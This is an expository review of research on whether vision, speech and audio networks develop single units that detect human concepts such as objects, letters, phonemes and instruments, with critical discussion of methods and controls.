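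When a network trained on ImageNet was retrained to recognise scenes, 117 of its conv5 units came to detect a different concept. The new concept was similar to the old one in shape for 47 of these units, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. Two dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit, and the white-dog unit came to match waterfalls. These units may have responded all along to visual features that their old and new concepts share.

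### How much of a layer the names cover

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that too few units and concepts match to support the claim that networks store human concepts in single units. By its reading of the results, even in ResNet only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cut-off for any concept, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. As many as 37 units match "aeroplane".

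This is a good reason not to treat a layer as a dictionary with one unit per concept. But the missing concepts matter less than they seem to. A quarter of 1,197 is still about 300 concepts, and the correlations from 2014 suggest that training a scene classifier does little to produce detectors for objects that don't help to tell scenes apart.

The share of units is harder to judge, because Network Dissection's published ratio divides the number of distinct concepts by the number of units. In that ratio, 37 aeroplane units count as only one concept, so a low ratio is compatible with a much larger share of units passing the cut-off. In the scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted a description for 76% of conv5's units, though they judged each unit only by the images that activated it most strongly.

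All of these networks are convolutional and date from 2017 or earlier, so their counts are not a guide to current large vision models, many of which are transformers. A hidden variable in a vision transformer has one value for each patch of the image, so a researcher could arrange those values as a map and score it in the same way. The map would be harder to interpret, because the layers mix information from all the patches and an active patch may reflect something elsewhere in the image. For example, in the small transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes, a probe could recover the total from the token of a single shape.

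### Parts of objects

An object classifier might detect parts such as wheels, heads and torsos before identifying the whole object. Earlier papers had claimed this based on a few striking pictures. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested the claim on 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Its main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet's object labels and then to detect objects from boxes drawn around them. Neither stage of training included labels for parts.

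The test setup helped the network considerably. The researchers used photographs from its training set and cropped them to each object's box, plus a little background. Every peak in a unit's activation map counted as a detection. A regression trained on labelled parts then moved and resized each detection to fit the part, and a search procedure chose the best combination of units. A detection was correct if its box and the part's box had an IoU of at least 0.4. The score was average precision, which summarises precision over different levels of recall.

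In conv5, the best single unit for each part scored 19.0% on average, and the best combination of units scored 24.2%. Without the resizing, single units scored only 6.1%. Using all 256 units at once lowered the score to 9.2%, because irrelevant units add false alarms. The researchers counted a part as having emerged if its best combination scored above 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts did. When the only requirement was detecting more than half of a part's instances, regardless of false alarms, 71 parts passed.

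Large parts scored best. Horse torsos scored 72.3% and horse ears 6.6%, and the correlation between a part's relative size and its score was 0.7. Some of the high scores come more from the resizing than from the network. With resizing, the best single filter in the first layer scored 73.0% for bottle bodies and 48.7% for horse torsos, although filters in that layer respond only to simple patterns such as edges and corners. A torso fills much of the horse's box, so a regression can find it from almost any starting point. The paper does not report the same analysis on an untrained network, which would have shown how many of the 34 parts pass for this reason.

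The result for people's heads is more convincing. The best single unit scored 6.6% in the first layer and 58.2% in conv5, and no combination of units improved on it.

The boxes in the training data made little difference. An AlexNet trained only on ImageNet's labels had a mean score of 23.2% for combinations in conv5, compared with 24.2% for the network also trained on boxes. A scene-trained AlexNet scored 18.1% in conv5, hardly more than its 17.5% in conv3. These differences are easier to interpret than the absolute scores, since every network received the same help. They suggest that a network learns parts of objects to the extent that they help it predict the final label.

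Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also started from individual units and had annotators look for a concept that each one responded to. For each conv5 unit and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs of that object that activated the unit most, and decided whether the unit highlighted the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of the units (18 of 256) highlighted a part of the object, 3% highlighted background such as grass, and 10% highlighted something else, such as a colour. For 78%, the annotators found no common concept.

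The 7% is an average over kinds of object, not the share of units that detect any part at all. A unit that detects wheels, for example, has none to mark in photographs of cats. Across all 4,096 pairs of unit and object, 7% is about 290 pairs, more than one for each unit in the layer. The same 18 units might account for all of these pairs, or nearly every unit might mark a part of some object. One unit marked wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

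By this method, which considers only the strongest responses, 59 of the labelled parts had a unit, compared with 34 by average precision.

Next, the researchers measured how much each unit contributed to recognising each kind of object. They set unit $j$ to zero and averaged the fall in the object's score over the set $I$ of photographs that show it:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\left(s_i - s_i^{(j)}\right)$$

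Here $s_i$ is the normal score for photograph $i$ and $s_i^{(j)}$ is the score without unit $j$. A unit counted as discriminative for an object if $\delta_j$ was more than twice the standard deviation across the layer. An average of nine units per object qualified. The average score was 69.2 with every unit in place. Removing the nine discriminative units together lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing all the others, about 247 units, lowered it by 28.8. This is evidence that the score depends on the discriminative units, as well as that those units track the object.

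Of the discriminative units, 40% responded to a part that people could name, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% responded to something else, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together, and 18% responded to nothing the annotators could identify. The training does not favour parts that have a name. Some bicycle units responded to a piece of the wheel, such as its lower edge, and one bird unit responded to wing and tail together.

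Even named parts vary in usefulness from one object to the next. When the researchers blacked out parts in the photographs, hiding a door or a wheel lowered the score for cars the most, but for buses the windows mattered most. Torsos mattered more for horses and cows than for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest this is because the wheels of a bus are often hidden in these photographs and many pictures of pets are close-ups. If so, the parts a network learns depend on how people take photographs as well as on what the objects look like.

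### Letters in written words

Written words are a cleaner case because people agree on what their parts are. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) trained a small convolutional network first on ImageNet's 1,000 object labels, then on those labels plus 1,000 written words. The words varied in font, case, size and location. Each whole word was one of the 2,000 categories, and the training included no labels for letters or their order. Networks that learned French words recognised 88.2% of test images.

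The researchers also continued to train other copies of the network on objects alone for the same length of time. In the layer before the output, these copies had an average of 4.2 units that responded more strongly to written words than to other images such as faces and objects, compared with between 40 and 100 in the networks trained on words. Because all the networks shared the same early training, the difference comes from the training on words. The letter units may still use lines and curves learned from the object training.

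Agrawal and Dehaene then asked whether a unit follows a letter's place in the image or its place in the word. For each unit, they took the letter that activated it most, say O, and the one that activated it least, say X. They made the strings OXXX, XOXX, XXOX and XXXO, and showed each string at five locations. A unit tied to a place in the image responds whenever the O falls there. A unit tied to order responds to the O as, for example, the second letter, wherever the string appears. The network's layers take their names from areas of the primate visual system:

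| Layer | Letter units tied to a place in the image | Letter units tied to a position in the word |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | 0% |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| avgIT | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The architecture accounts for much of the final step. The avgIT layer has no weights of its own and averages each IT filter over the whole image. Averaging discards location, so it can't distinguish a second letter from a third, and information about order has to come from the layers below.

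Those layers seem to begin by detecting something simpler, whether there is a blank next to the letter. To test this, the researchers put spaces between the letters. One V2 unit had responded to J at the start of a word. With spaced letters, it responded to J after any blank, even in the middle of the word, so it would have been wrong to label it a detector for "J in first position". V4 units behaved similarly, while IT units still responded according to the letter's position in the word.

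The connections between layers support this account. One IT unit responded most to G at the start of a word. It was excited by V4 units that responded to G anywhere in their part of the image, and by others that responded to several round letters after a blank. V4 units that responded at the edges of words inhibited IT units for middle letters. These observations describe responses and weights in example units, and do not test whether the network's answer depends on those units.

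Few of these units are pure letter detectors. Many respond to several letters, and Agrawal and Dehaene expect that a unit for the letter O might also respond to a picture of a ball. They describe a word as encoded by many units together, each carrying partial information about the letters and their order.

### Findings in mammograms

In medicine, doctors may read explanations that use the names given to units. *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) retrained a ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify mammogram patches as normal, benign or malignant. The patch labels came from outlines of benign and malignant tissue and did not name the signs that radiologists look for, such as calcifications.

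The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, too many for experts to annotate, so Wu and colleagues ranked them by influence (a unit's highest activity on an image multiplied by its weight to the chosen class). For each of the three classes, they kept the 20 units that were most often influential. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at the patches that activated each unit most, and at least one of them named a medical finding for 45 of the 60 units. These findings included spiculation (lines radiating from a mass) and benign calcifications in blood vessels.

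The 75% success rate applies only to influential units and probably overstates the share for the whole layer, since Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found nameable units several times more often among discriminative units than among the rest. The rate also includes units that only one of the experts could name, and it is based only on the patches that activated each unit most strongly. Some units, such as one for masses with smooth edges, might already have responded to similar shapes after ImageNet training, but the mammogram paper reports no comparison with the network before mammogram training.

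Wu and colleagues checked the names by comparing them with the radiologists' reports on the same mammograms, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The name of the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average. This score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random name from the list would score, because all the names and reports describe breast tissue.

The influence score is an approximation. A ResNet averages a unit's activity over the image before applying the weight, but the score uses the peak activity, so a unit that is strongly active in only one small area can rank higher than it would by its actual contribution.

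One misclassified mammogram shows how a unit's name can mislead. The network judged a benign mass to be malignant, and the unit that most influenced this decision was one the experts had linked to calcified vessels, a benign finding. Wu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the mistake. But a unit that pushes the answer towards "malignant" is not serving as evidence of a benign finding, even if calcified vessels activate it most. The experts had named the unit from the image patches that activated it most, without regard to which way it moved the answer.

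## Evidence from speech networks: phonemes and word parts

Spoken words, like written words, have parts that people agree on. Most of the studies below use a set of 39 phonemes, which is enough to transcribe any English word. A network that learned to detect these phonemes could reuse the detectors across its whole vocabulary, so identifying phonemes is an obvious candidate for an intermediate sub-task in word recognition.

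Linguists describe phonemes by their phonetic features. For a consonant, these include the place where the speaker blocks or narrows the flow of air (the lips for /p/, the ridge behind the teeth for /t/), the manner (a complete stop for /p/, a hiss for /s/, air through the nose for /n/) and voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate). /p/ and /t/ differ only in place, while /p/ and /n/ differ in all three. A unit might therefore detect something simpler than a specific phoneme, such as whether the sound is nasal.

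Phonemes are hard to detect because they have no fixed acoustic pattern. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) describes two classic experiments. In one, listeners could easily tell the /d/ of /di/ from the /d/ of /du/ when they heard each consonant alone, but heard the same /d/ in the complete syllables. In the other, listeners heard /b/ when the vocal cords began to vibrate after a delay of less than 25 milliseconds and /p/ when the delay was longer, and they missed larger differences in delay on the same side of that boundary. A phoneme detector therefore has to ignore some large differences in sound and respond to some small ones. A unit that responds to /d/ only before one vowel, or only in one person's voice, detects something narrower than the phoneme.

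### Labels that name or spell the phonemes

*Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) studied a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, whose training labels were the phonemes themselves. Selectivity for manner and place of articulation appeared in the first hidden layer and became clearer in deeper ones.

The labels in this study specified the sub-task, so the study is mainly useful for showing what units look like when a network has certainly learned phonemes. Units that preferred the same feature responded to different examples of it, so each was tuned to a particular acoustic version. Even in this network, the hidden layers did not simply have one unit for each phoneme.

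In a follow-up that measured this more directly, Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016, *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*) trained a network with the same layout on phoneme labels and compared two measures. For the first, they guessed the phoneme at one moment from the labels of the moments when the whole layer's activity was most similar. The second was the mutual information between each unit's activity and the phoneme labels, which is the number of bits that the unit alone provides about the phoneme.

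In deeper layers, guesses of the phoneme from the whole layer's activity improved by up to 11%, and that activity carried less information about whether the speaker was a man or a woman. But fewer single units were highly informative. Someone searching for single-unit phoneme detectors would therefore find fewer in the layers that separate phonemes best.

For speech recognisers trained on written text, such as OpenAI's Whisper, the labels give less direct information about phonemes. A unit in such a network that detects the sound /s/, rather than a letter, should still respond to the start of "city" and "sit" but not "cat".

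### Random word codes

EARSHOT's random word codes remove this problem. Every 10 milliseconds, the network receives a new slice of the spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Its one hidden layer consists of recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose gates let them keep information for varying lengths of time. At every moment, the training target is the code of the word being spoken.

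Magnuson and colleagues recorded each of the 1,000 words in ten synthetic voices. They trained ten copies of the network and left a different voice out of each. For each of the nine remaining voices, they also left out 100 words. To count as recognised, a word's code had to lead all the others by a clear margin for at least 100 milliseconds, and no other code could overtake it before the word ended. They then resumed training with every recording included:

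| Recordings | Recognised after the main training | Recognised after training on all recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the main training | 88% | 93% |
| Excluded words in a familiar voice | 67% | 89% |
| Excluded voice | 33% (from 4% to 78%, depending on the voice) | 86% |

The network was trained on the excluded words in other voices. A test with completely new words would be impossible, because a word's code is random and can't be predicted from its sound. The 67% therefore measures how well the network handles new pairings of words and voices that were both in its training data. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 words, so even 33% shows that much of what the network learned carries over to an unfamiliar voice.

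But if the network recognised words through phoneme detectors that worked for any speaker, its accuracy should not fall to 4% on some voices. Magnuson's group acknowledge that the network may have memorised its training patterns to some degree. Calculating the phoneme selectivity index from the excluded voice alone would show whether the units' preferences carry over to a new voice or are specific to the voices in the training set.

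The synthetic speech raises a related doubt. The voices came from a text-to-speech program on Apple computers. *A tale of two lexica* (Avcu, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), which used the same program, reports that the program builds words by joining selected pieces of speech. Two words in the same voice could therefore contain the same piece of audio. The syllables used to test the units came from these voices too, so a unit might respond to a familiar piece of audio and score as though it had detected a phoneme. Recordings of people would rule this out, because nobody says a phoneme exactly the same way twice.

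The paper reports that about half of the units show structured responses. The published charts include 239 of the 512 units (47%) for phonemes and 156 (30%) for phonetic features. The paper and its supplement differ on how the researchers calculated the index. The paper gives a margin of 0.3 over the first 100 milliseconds of the phoneme, while the supplement gives 0.15 over the first 60.

Magnuson and colleagues report that they excluded only units that scored zero for every phoneme from the phoneme analysis. A unit could apparently be counted among the 239 with a single point out of a possible 38. "About half" therefore refers to units with some preference among phonemes, and the share that could serve as phoneme detectors must be smaller. This fits the paper's description of the code as distributed.

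The timing of the responses supports the same conclusion. About 5% of the units responded briefly at the start of a phoneme, and another 20% responded at the start and stayed active. About 35% responded after a delay, and 29% had more complex patterns. An index that covers only the first 60 or 100 milliseconds will miss much of the delayed units' responses. A longer window would not entirely solve this, because each test syllable contains a second phoneme, and a late response might be to that one.

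Magnuson's group compared the units with recordings from the surface of the human brain. For each phonetic feature $f$, they listed the selectivity scores of all the units as a vector $v_f$, and calculated how different every pair of features looked to the network:

$$D_{fg} = 1 - \cos(v_f, v_g)$$

They did the same for the electrodes and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.895 for features. For phonemes it was 0.607, but the brain recordings matched a textbook chart of phonetic features about as well (0.652). Phonemes that share features tend to sound alike, so the network and the brain could agree just because both respond to the sound. Magnuson and his co-authors accept that the resemblance doesn't show that the two work the same way.

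Neither the paper nor its supplement reports an untrained control. The omission matters more for EARSHOT than for most networks because the selectivity index measures a recurrent network's responses moment by moment, and Chrupała and colleagues found that random weights did nearly as well as trained ones in that situation. EARSHOT's units do track phonetic structure, but nobody has shown how much of that comes from learning to recognise words.

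*Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition* (Brodbeck, Hannagan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 2,934 words, 15 synthetic voices and one human voice. In one version, every word had its own output unit, so the targets treated all pairs of words as equally unrelated. After training, words that began with the same phonemes tended to have more similar weights from the hidden layer to their output units. The correlation between the number of shared initial phonemes and the distance between the weights was −0.25.

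The first sounds of "beaker" fit "beetle" equally well, so the network does best by raising both outputs until the words diverge, which it can do if their weights are similar. The network has therefore learned something about the sounds of words that its targets did not contain. However, the correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, and the explanation would work just as well if no unit detected /b/, because it requires only that the beginnings of the two words sound alike.

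### The same recordings with different targets

Avcu and colleagues trained three networks on the same recordings of 883 words spoken by ten synthetic voices, but gave each network a different target. Each network had 512 LSTM units. The first network's target described how to pronounce the word. It had a slot for each position in each syllable, and each slot held 29 yes-or-no values for the features of the phoneme in that position. The second network's target represented the word's meaning through the contexts in which it occurs, by marking which of 1,007 three-word templates, such as "__ as a", the word fitted. The third network had to produce both targets.

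After training, the researchers grouped the recordings by the similarity of the hidden activity they produced, and measured how well the groups matched two classifications: seven types of first sound, such as nasals and fricatives, and nine parts of speech, such as plural noun and past-tense verb. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They also calculated a phoneme selectivity index for every unit, arranged the phonemes in a tree according to which units preferred them, and correlated this tree with a standard one for English.

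| Measure | Pronunciation target | Both targets | Meaning target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings identified correctly | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Match with type of first sound | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Match with part of speech | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with the English phoneme tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The three networks received the same sound and had the same hidden layer, so only their different targets can explain the differences between them. The target seems to have a large effect on how the activity is organised as a whole and a smaller one on the units' phoneme preferences, where the meaning network still reaches 0.57.

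That 0.57 is hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison. Avcu and colleagues suggest that all three networks grouped phonemes sensibly because they all received detailed acoustic input. If so, a network with random weights might score nearly as well, and only the difference of 0.15 between the first and last columns would be due to the training target. Some of that difference may also be due to how well the networks learned. On new recordings, the pronunciation network's outputs were much closer to their targets than the meaning network's (an average cosine similarity of 0.89 against 0.66).

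The pronunciation network's target lists the phonetic features of every phoneme in the word, so the paper is generous in describing the network as having discovered phonemes without explicit training. To reproduce the target, the network must output whether the first sound is a nasal, for example. Its score of 0.36 is better evidence that the hidden layer holds what the output requires than that an unlabelled sub-task emerged. The part-of-speech score for the meaning network has a milder version of the same problem, since some parts of speech fit a template such as "__ as a" far more readily than others.

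Morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or a grammatical role, are a better test than phonemes. "Fathers", for example, contains the morphemes "father" and "-s". Of the 883 words, 631 had at least one of 20 affixes (prefixes or suffixes). The meaning target has no entry for "-ing", but words that end in "-ing" fit many of the same templates, so detecting the ending would help the network predict the target. Avcu and colleagues scored each unit's preference for each affix, much as they did for phonemes, and grouped affixes that the same units preferred.

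In the meaning network, the affixes that form nouns were grouped together, along with those that form adjectives. For example, "-ment" and the plural "-s" had similar patterns of preference across the units, although they sound nothing alike. The pronunciation network produced no sensible grouping. This difference is what one would expect if a network learns the word parts that are useful for its target, but the evidence is a set of tree diagrams. The paper gives no score for how well the trees match and no count of selective units. The index also covers the whole recording, so a unit's preference for a suffix might come from the words that contain it.

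The networks' mistakes matched their targets less closely. All three tended to confuse words that sound alike, and misidentified "killing" as "killed". Avcu's group had expected the meaning network to output something like "murdering". They attribute this to the vocabulary, which contains many forms of the same words, so words with similar meanings usually sound similar too.

### Matching speech with pictures

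Some networks learn from speech without any target for individual words. Alishahi and her co-authors studied one that learned to match photographs with spoken captions. It turns a caption $u$ and a picture $i$ into two lists of numbers and measures the distance $d(u, i)$ between them. If $u'$ is a caption for some other picture, training reduces

$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha + d(u, i) - d(u', i)\big)$$

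This term is zero once the right caption is closer to the picture than the wrong caption by a margin of $\alpha$. A second term does the same for wrong pictures. The targets indicate only which caption goes with which picture.

The researchers tested each layer with groups of three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my". "Me" differs from each of the others by one phoneme, while "be" and "my" differ by two. A layer passes if its activity for "my" is closer to its activity for "me" than to its activity for "be", which would happen 50% of the time by chance. To pass consistently over 34,288 groups, a layer has to represent /m/ similarly whichever vowel follows.

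| Layer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Input features | 72% |
| Convolutional layer | 73% |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 83% |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 84% |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 80% |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 77% |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 75% |
| Final caption vector | 67% |

A linear probe trained to name phonemes gave the same order, with the best results in the first two recurrent layers. The later decline makes sense because the network has to match a caption with a picture, and the exact sounds matter less once it has extracted the caption's meaning. To check this, Alishahi and colleagues replaced words in recorded captions with synonyms and trained a classifier to tell which version each recording contained. The classifier made few mistakes using any of the recurrent layers but noticeably more using the final caption vector, which had lost some of the difference in sound between synonyms.

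These results concern whole layers, so they don't show that any single unit detects a phoneme. The experiment used synthetic speech and had no untrained network for comparison. Later work by Chrupała's group suggests that recurrence alone could account for part of the increase from 73% to 83%, though it used different tests.

Hsu and colleagues studied a convolutional network that learned the same kind of matching from natural speech: over 400,000 unscripted captions by 2,954 speakers. They cite earlier analyses of such networks, which found phoneme-like detectors in layers near the input and word detectors in layers near the output. Their own experiment tested how useful each layer is to a separate speech recogniser. They fed the layer's activity to the recogniser in place of ordinary sound features, trained the recogniser on one kind of speech, and tested it on that kind and on others.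 The figures are the percentages of words it got wrong:

| Input to the recogniser | Trained on clean speech, tested on clean speech | Trained on clean speech, tested with added noise | Trained on men, tested on men | Trained on men, tested on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound features | 4.0 | 50.8 | 20.4 | 31.2 |
| Layer 1 | 2.9 | 38.5 | 21.5 | 30.7 |
| Layer 2 | 4.2 | 25.2 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
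| Layer 3 | 7.2 | 25.2 | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Layer 4 | 15.0 | 36.4 | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Layer 1 gives the best results on clean speech, and errors rise with each layer after it, which suggests that later layers lose detail about the sounds. Layer 2 is nearly as good as ordinary features on clean speech and far better with noise. It also cuts the gap between men and women from 10.8 points to 5.1. Its activity seems to keep most of the differences between phonemes and drop much of the difference between speakers. EARSHOT struggled to do this with ten synthetic voices, although the two experiments measure it in different ways.

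Hsu and colleagues varied the amount of training data, though they did not test random weights. As the number of captions rose from 80,000 to 200,000 to 400,000, the average error over all the clean and noisy conditions fell from 39.5% to 37.5% to 33.1% for layer 2, but rose slightly for layer 1, from 41.7% to 44.0%. The architecture was the same each time, so the improvement in layer 2 must come from learning to match more captions with pictures. Architecture still matters, since a simpler network trained on the same captions often did worse than ordinary sound features.

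### Learning from sound alone

A network can also train on speech with no labels, words or pictures. Räsänen and colleagues trained autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, on segments of speech about a tenth of a second long. They reasoned that a phoneme takes fewer bits to describe than the details of a sound, so a network that has to pass speech through a narrow layer might learn to represent phonemes.

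In an autoencoder with five layers of 256 units, guesses based on a whole layer identified the phoneme correctly 64.0% of the time in the first layer and 64.6% in the last. For the speaker's sex, the figures were 84.7% and 84.9%. Across all the network sizes tested, no layer beat the raw input by more than 2.7%. Narrowing the middle layer to eight units made the phonemes harder to recover. More training did not help, and neither did a simpler data set with one speaker and about 80 words.

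The result fits the task, because an autoencoder has to reproduce the speaker's voice along with the words, so representing two people's /d/ as the same sound doesn't help it. A network that has to name a word or find a picture doesn't need to preserve the voice. This supports the view that phoneme-like units depend on a training target that makes them useful, though only for networks of this type. Räsänen and his co-authors note that recurrent networks, which take in more context, might behave differently.

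Other networks of this general kind did show phoneme-like structure. *Measuring the Perceptual Availability of Phonological Features During Language Acquisition* (Shain and Elsner, 2019) describes autoencoders with binary units, trained on English and on Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. They produced clusters that partly matched phonemes. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* describes a network that represents sound with a small number of active units. Its lower layers showed no clear phoneme selectivity, but in one of its highest layers, each of 173 active units responded strongly to a subset of the phonemes.

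The results may conflict because binary and sparse networks have to sort sounds into something like categories, while Räsänen's autoencoders could represent any degree of difference between sounds. A binary unit has to be on or off, and a sparse network can use only a few units at a time. HuBERT, a widely used speech model trained without human labels, also learns to predict categories, because its targets come from clustering the audio. A phoneme-selective unit in HuBERT would therefore be a little less surprising than one in an ordinary autoencoder.

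### Recognition without phonemes

Phonemes may not be the parts a learner needs. Infants up to eight months old can tell apart speech sounds from foreign languages, but by 10 to 12 months they have trouble with similar sounds that their own language does not distinguish. The usual explanation is that they have learned the phonetic categories of their language. *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (2021) disputes this and offers an account of early learning that does not require categories the size of phonemes. If that account is right, a network could also become sensitive to a language's contrasts without any unit or direction that corresponds to a phoneme.

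Arnold and colleagues (2017) built a model that recognises words without phoneme units. It identified 25% of the words in a test on which human listeners scored between 20% and 44%. A system can therefore reach the lower part of the human range on this test without detecting phonemes first, so a score at that level is not by itself evidence that a network has learned to detect phonemes. The result does not show whether phoneme detectors would improve a network's score, or whether a network with hidden layers would learn them anyway.

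## Evidence from music and everyday sound

A banjo suggests country music and a distorted guitar suggests rock, so a network that learns to name genres might do it partly by detecting instruments. This makes instrument detection a natural candidate for an intermediate sub-task, as lamp detection is in scene classification. It is harder to study because instruments play at the same time and at overlapping frequencies, which makes a guitar harder to outline in a spectrogram than a lamp in a photograph.

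### Instruments in networks trained on genre or listening habits

The best-known examples come from *Recommending music on Spotify with deep learning*, a blog post by Dieleman (2014), then an intern at Spotify. He trained a convolutional network on 30-second excerpts from about half a million popular tracks. The target for each track was a list of 40 numbers, calculated from listening data, that tends to be similar for songs with similar audiences. The targets included no instrument or genre labels.

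Dieleman selected some of the units and listened to the ten songs in the test set that activated each one most. One of the 256 units in the first layer seemed to respond to bass drums, another to vibrato singing, and another to singers whose notes were a major third apart. Units in the last hidden layer seemed to respond to styles, such as gospel or deep house.

These descriptions are based entirely on listening. The test set had nearly half a million songs, so a playlist of ten covers about 0.002% of it. Dieleman had chosen the first-layer units because they looked interesting, and he acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. One unit's playlist mixed unaccompanied choirs with smooth jazz. Another contained Chinese pop, and he could not tell whether the unit responded to the language or to something else about the style.

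The name "vibrato unit" may be too specific. A first-layer unit covers four frames of the spectrogram, or about a fifth of a second. Vibrato usually has five to seven cycles a second, so the unit covers little more than one cycle. It may respond to any voice whose pitch slides up or down, in which case songs with heavy vibrato would still activate it most strongly.

The evidence for the kick-drum unit that Choi and colleagues found in their genre classifier also comes from listening to reconstructed sound, in this case from only four excerpts (a Bach piano piece, two pop songs and a hip-hop track). The reconstruction uses the phase (the timing of the waves at each frequency) of the original recording, so some of the clarity of the kick drum they heard may come from the recording.

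The first layer's weights apply directly to the spectrogram, so the researchers could check their descriptions of its units against the weights. Two units had weights that pick out vertical edges, where sound begins suddenly at many frequencies at once. This is good evidence that the units detect onsets, but not that they detect drums specifically, since a plucked string also has a sudden onset.

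Choi's group also tested the whole network with 224 artificial signals, which combined seven instruments, eight types of chord and four keys. They compared the units' reconstructed spectrograms for pairs of signals that differed in only one of these. Changing the instrument made the most difference in the first layer and much less in the fifth. If the network were building instrument detectors on its way to the genre, we might expect the instrument to make more difference in the deeper layers. But the result is an average over all 64 units in each layer, which could hide a few selective ones. None of the seven instruments was a drum, so the experiment could not test the kick-drum unit.

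In *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2018) object that the playlist method needs an expert to listen to songs for every unit. They instead correlated units with properties a computer can calculate. In VGGish, a network trained on labelled YouTube clips, one of the 4,096 units in a late layer correlated at 0.76 with the loudness of instrument recordings, so loudness accounts for 58% of the variation in that unit's activity. A listener who heard only the ten songs that activated it most might well have named it after drums or electric guitars.

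In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Das and Hitzler (2026) tested their descriptions of hidden units on new data but came no closer to finding instrument detectors. They trained one small network to recognise five genres and another to recognise five instruments. Each network received 57 properties calculated from a three-second clip, such as its tempo and average energy, rather than the sound itself. They converted some of the same properties into tags ("loud" for the top quarter of clips by energy, "soft" for the bottom quarter) and searched for the combination of tags that best described each of the 32 units in the last hidden layer.

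Seven units in the genre network and nine in the instrument network passed both checks. For example, one genre unit matched "noisy and soft". The first check was lenient because it only required five out of ten clips with the right tags to activate the unit strongly. The larger problem is that the tags are thresholds on the network's own inputs. A match shows how a unit combines those inputs, but a unit with random weights also combines them, and the paper reports no untrained control.

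The evidence that networks trained only on genre or listening habits learn to detect instruments comes mostly from what a few people heard in a few recordings. Multitrack recordings, which keep each instrument on a separate track, would allow a much better test. A researcher could play the network the same songs with and without the drums, at equal loudness, and count how often a unit's activity crosses its threshold. The researcher would also need to run the test on an untrained network for comparison.

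### Music detectors in a network trained without music

In *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024) used AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips that people have labelled with 527 categories of sound, such as speech or barking. Before training, they removed every clip with a label related to music, including singing, humming and rapping. They also checked the remaining clips and removed another 507 (about 4.5%) that contained music. In *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) used only AudioSet's labels to remove music and speech, and report that 6% of music and 9% of speech remained.

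The network had four convolutional layers. It averaged each of the last layer's 256 activation maps into a single number, and Kim's group treated these 256 numbers as the units. They trained five copies from different random starting weights. To rank the units, they calculated a music-selectivity index:

$$\text{MSI} = \frac{m_{music} - m_{other}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{music}^2}{n_{music}} + \dfrac{s_{other}^2}{n_{other}}}}$$

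Here $m$ is the unit's average response to a type of sound, $s$ is the standard deviation of its responses, and $n$ is the number of clips. The index grows with the number of clips, so a high value does not by itself mean a strong preference. Kim and his co-authors therefore used it only to select the top 12.5% of units, and measured those units' responses to different clips. On average, the units responded 2.07 times more strongly to music than to other sounds.

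Every network has a top 12.5%, including one with random weights, so the number of "music-selective" units is uninformative. The useful evidence comes from comparing networks, which the researchers did with the AudioSet clips and 165 two-second sounds from an earlier brain-imaging study. They also tested a bank of Gabor filters, which are not learned and respond to ripples of a particular spacing in the spectrogram.

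| Source of the features | Response to music divided by response to other sounds (165 sounds) | Average precision when a linear classifier looks for music (AudioSet) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained without music | 1.88 | 0.887 |
| Network trained with music | 1.61 | – |
| Untrained network | 1.03 | – |
| Gabor filters | 0.95 | 0.828 |
| Main components of the spectrogram | – | 0.437 |
| Guessing | – | 0.266 |

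The untrained network showed almost no preference for music, so the preference comes from training. Leaving music out of the training data did not weaken the preference. The network trained without music scored higher than the one trained with it, but the test included only 70 seconds of music, and the two did not differ significantly on AudioSet clips.

In the last column, however, Gabor filters achieve about 90% of the network's improvement over guessing, so most of the information about whether a clip contains music is available without any learning. Training mainly changed how that information is arranged. On AudioSet clips, the most music-selective Gabor filters responded only 1.12 times more strongly to music, compared with 2.07 times for the network's units. Training therefore appears to matter much less when measured with a linear classifier than when measured with this ratio.

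A ratio of about 2 is also modest for units called detectors. *How AI gets musical instinct*, the researchers' plain-language summary, says the units show "minimal response" to sounds such as speech and machinery. The paper's description is more careful and states that the units' response to other sounds is relatively high compared with the human brain's.

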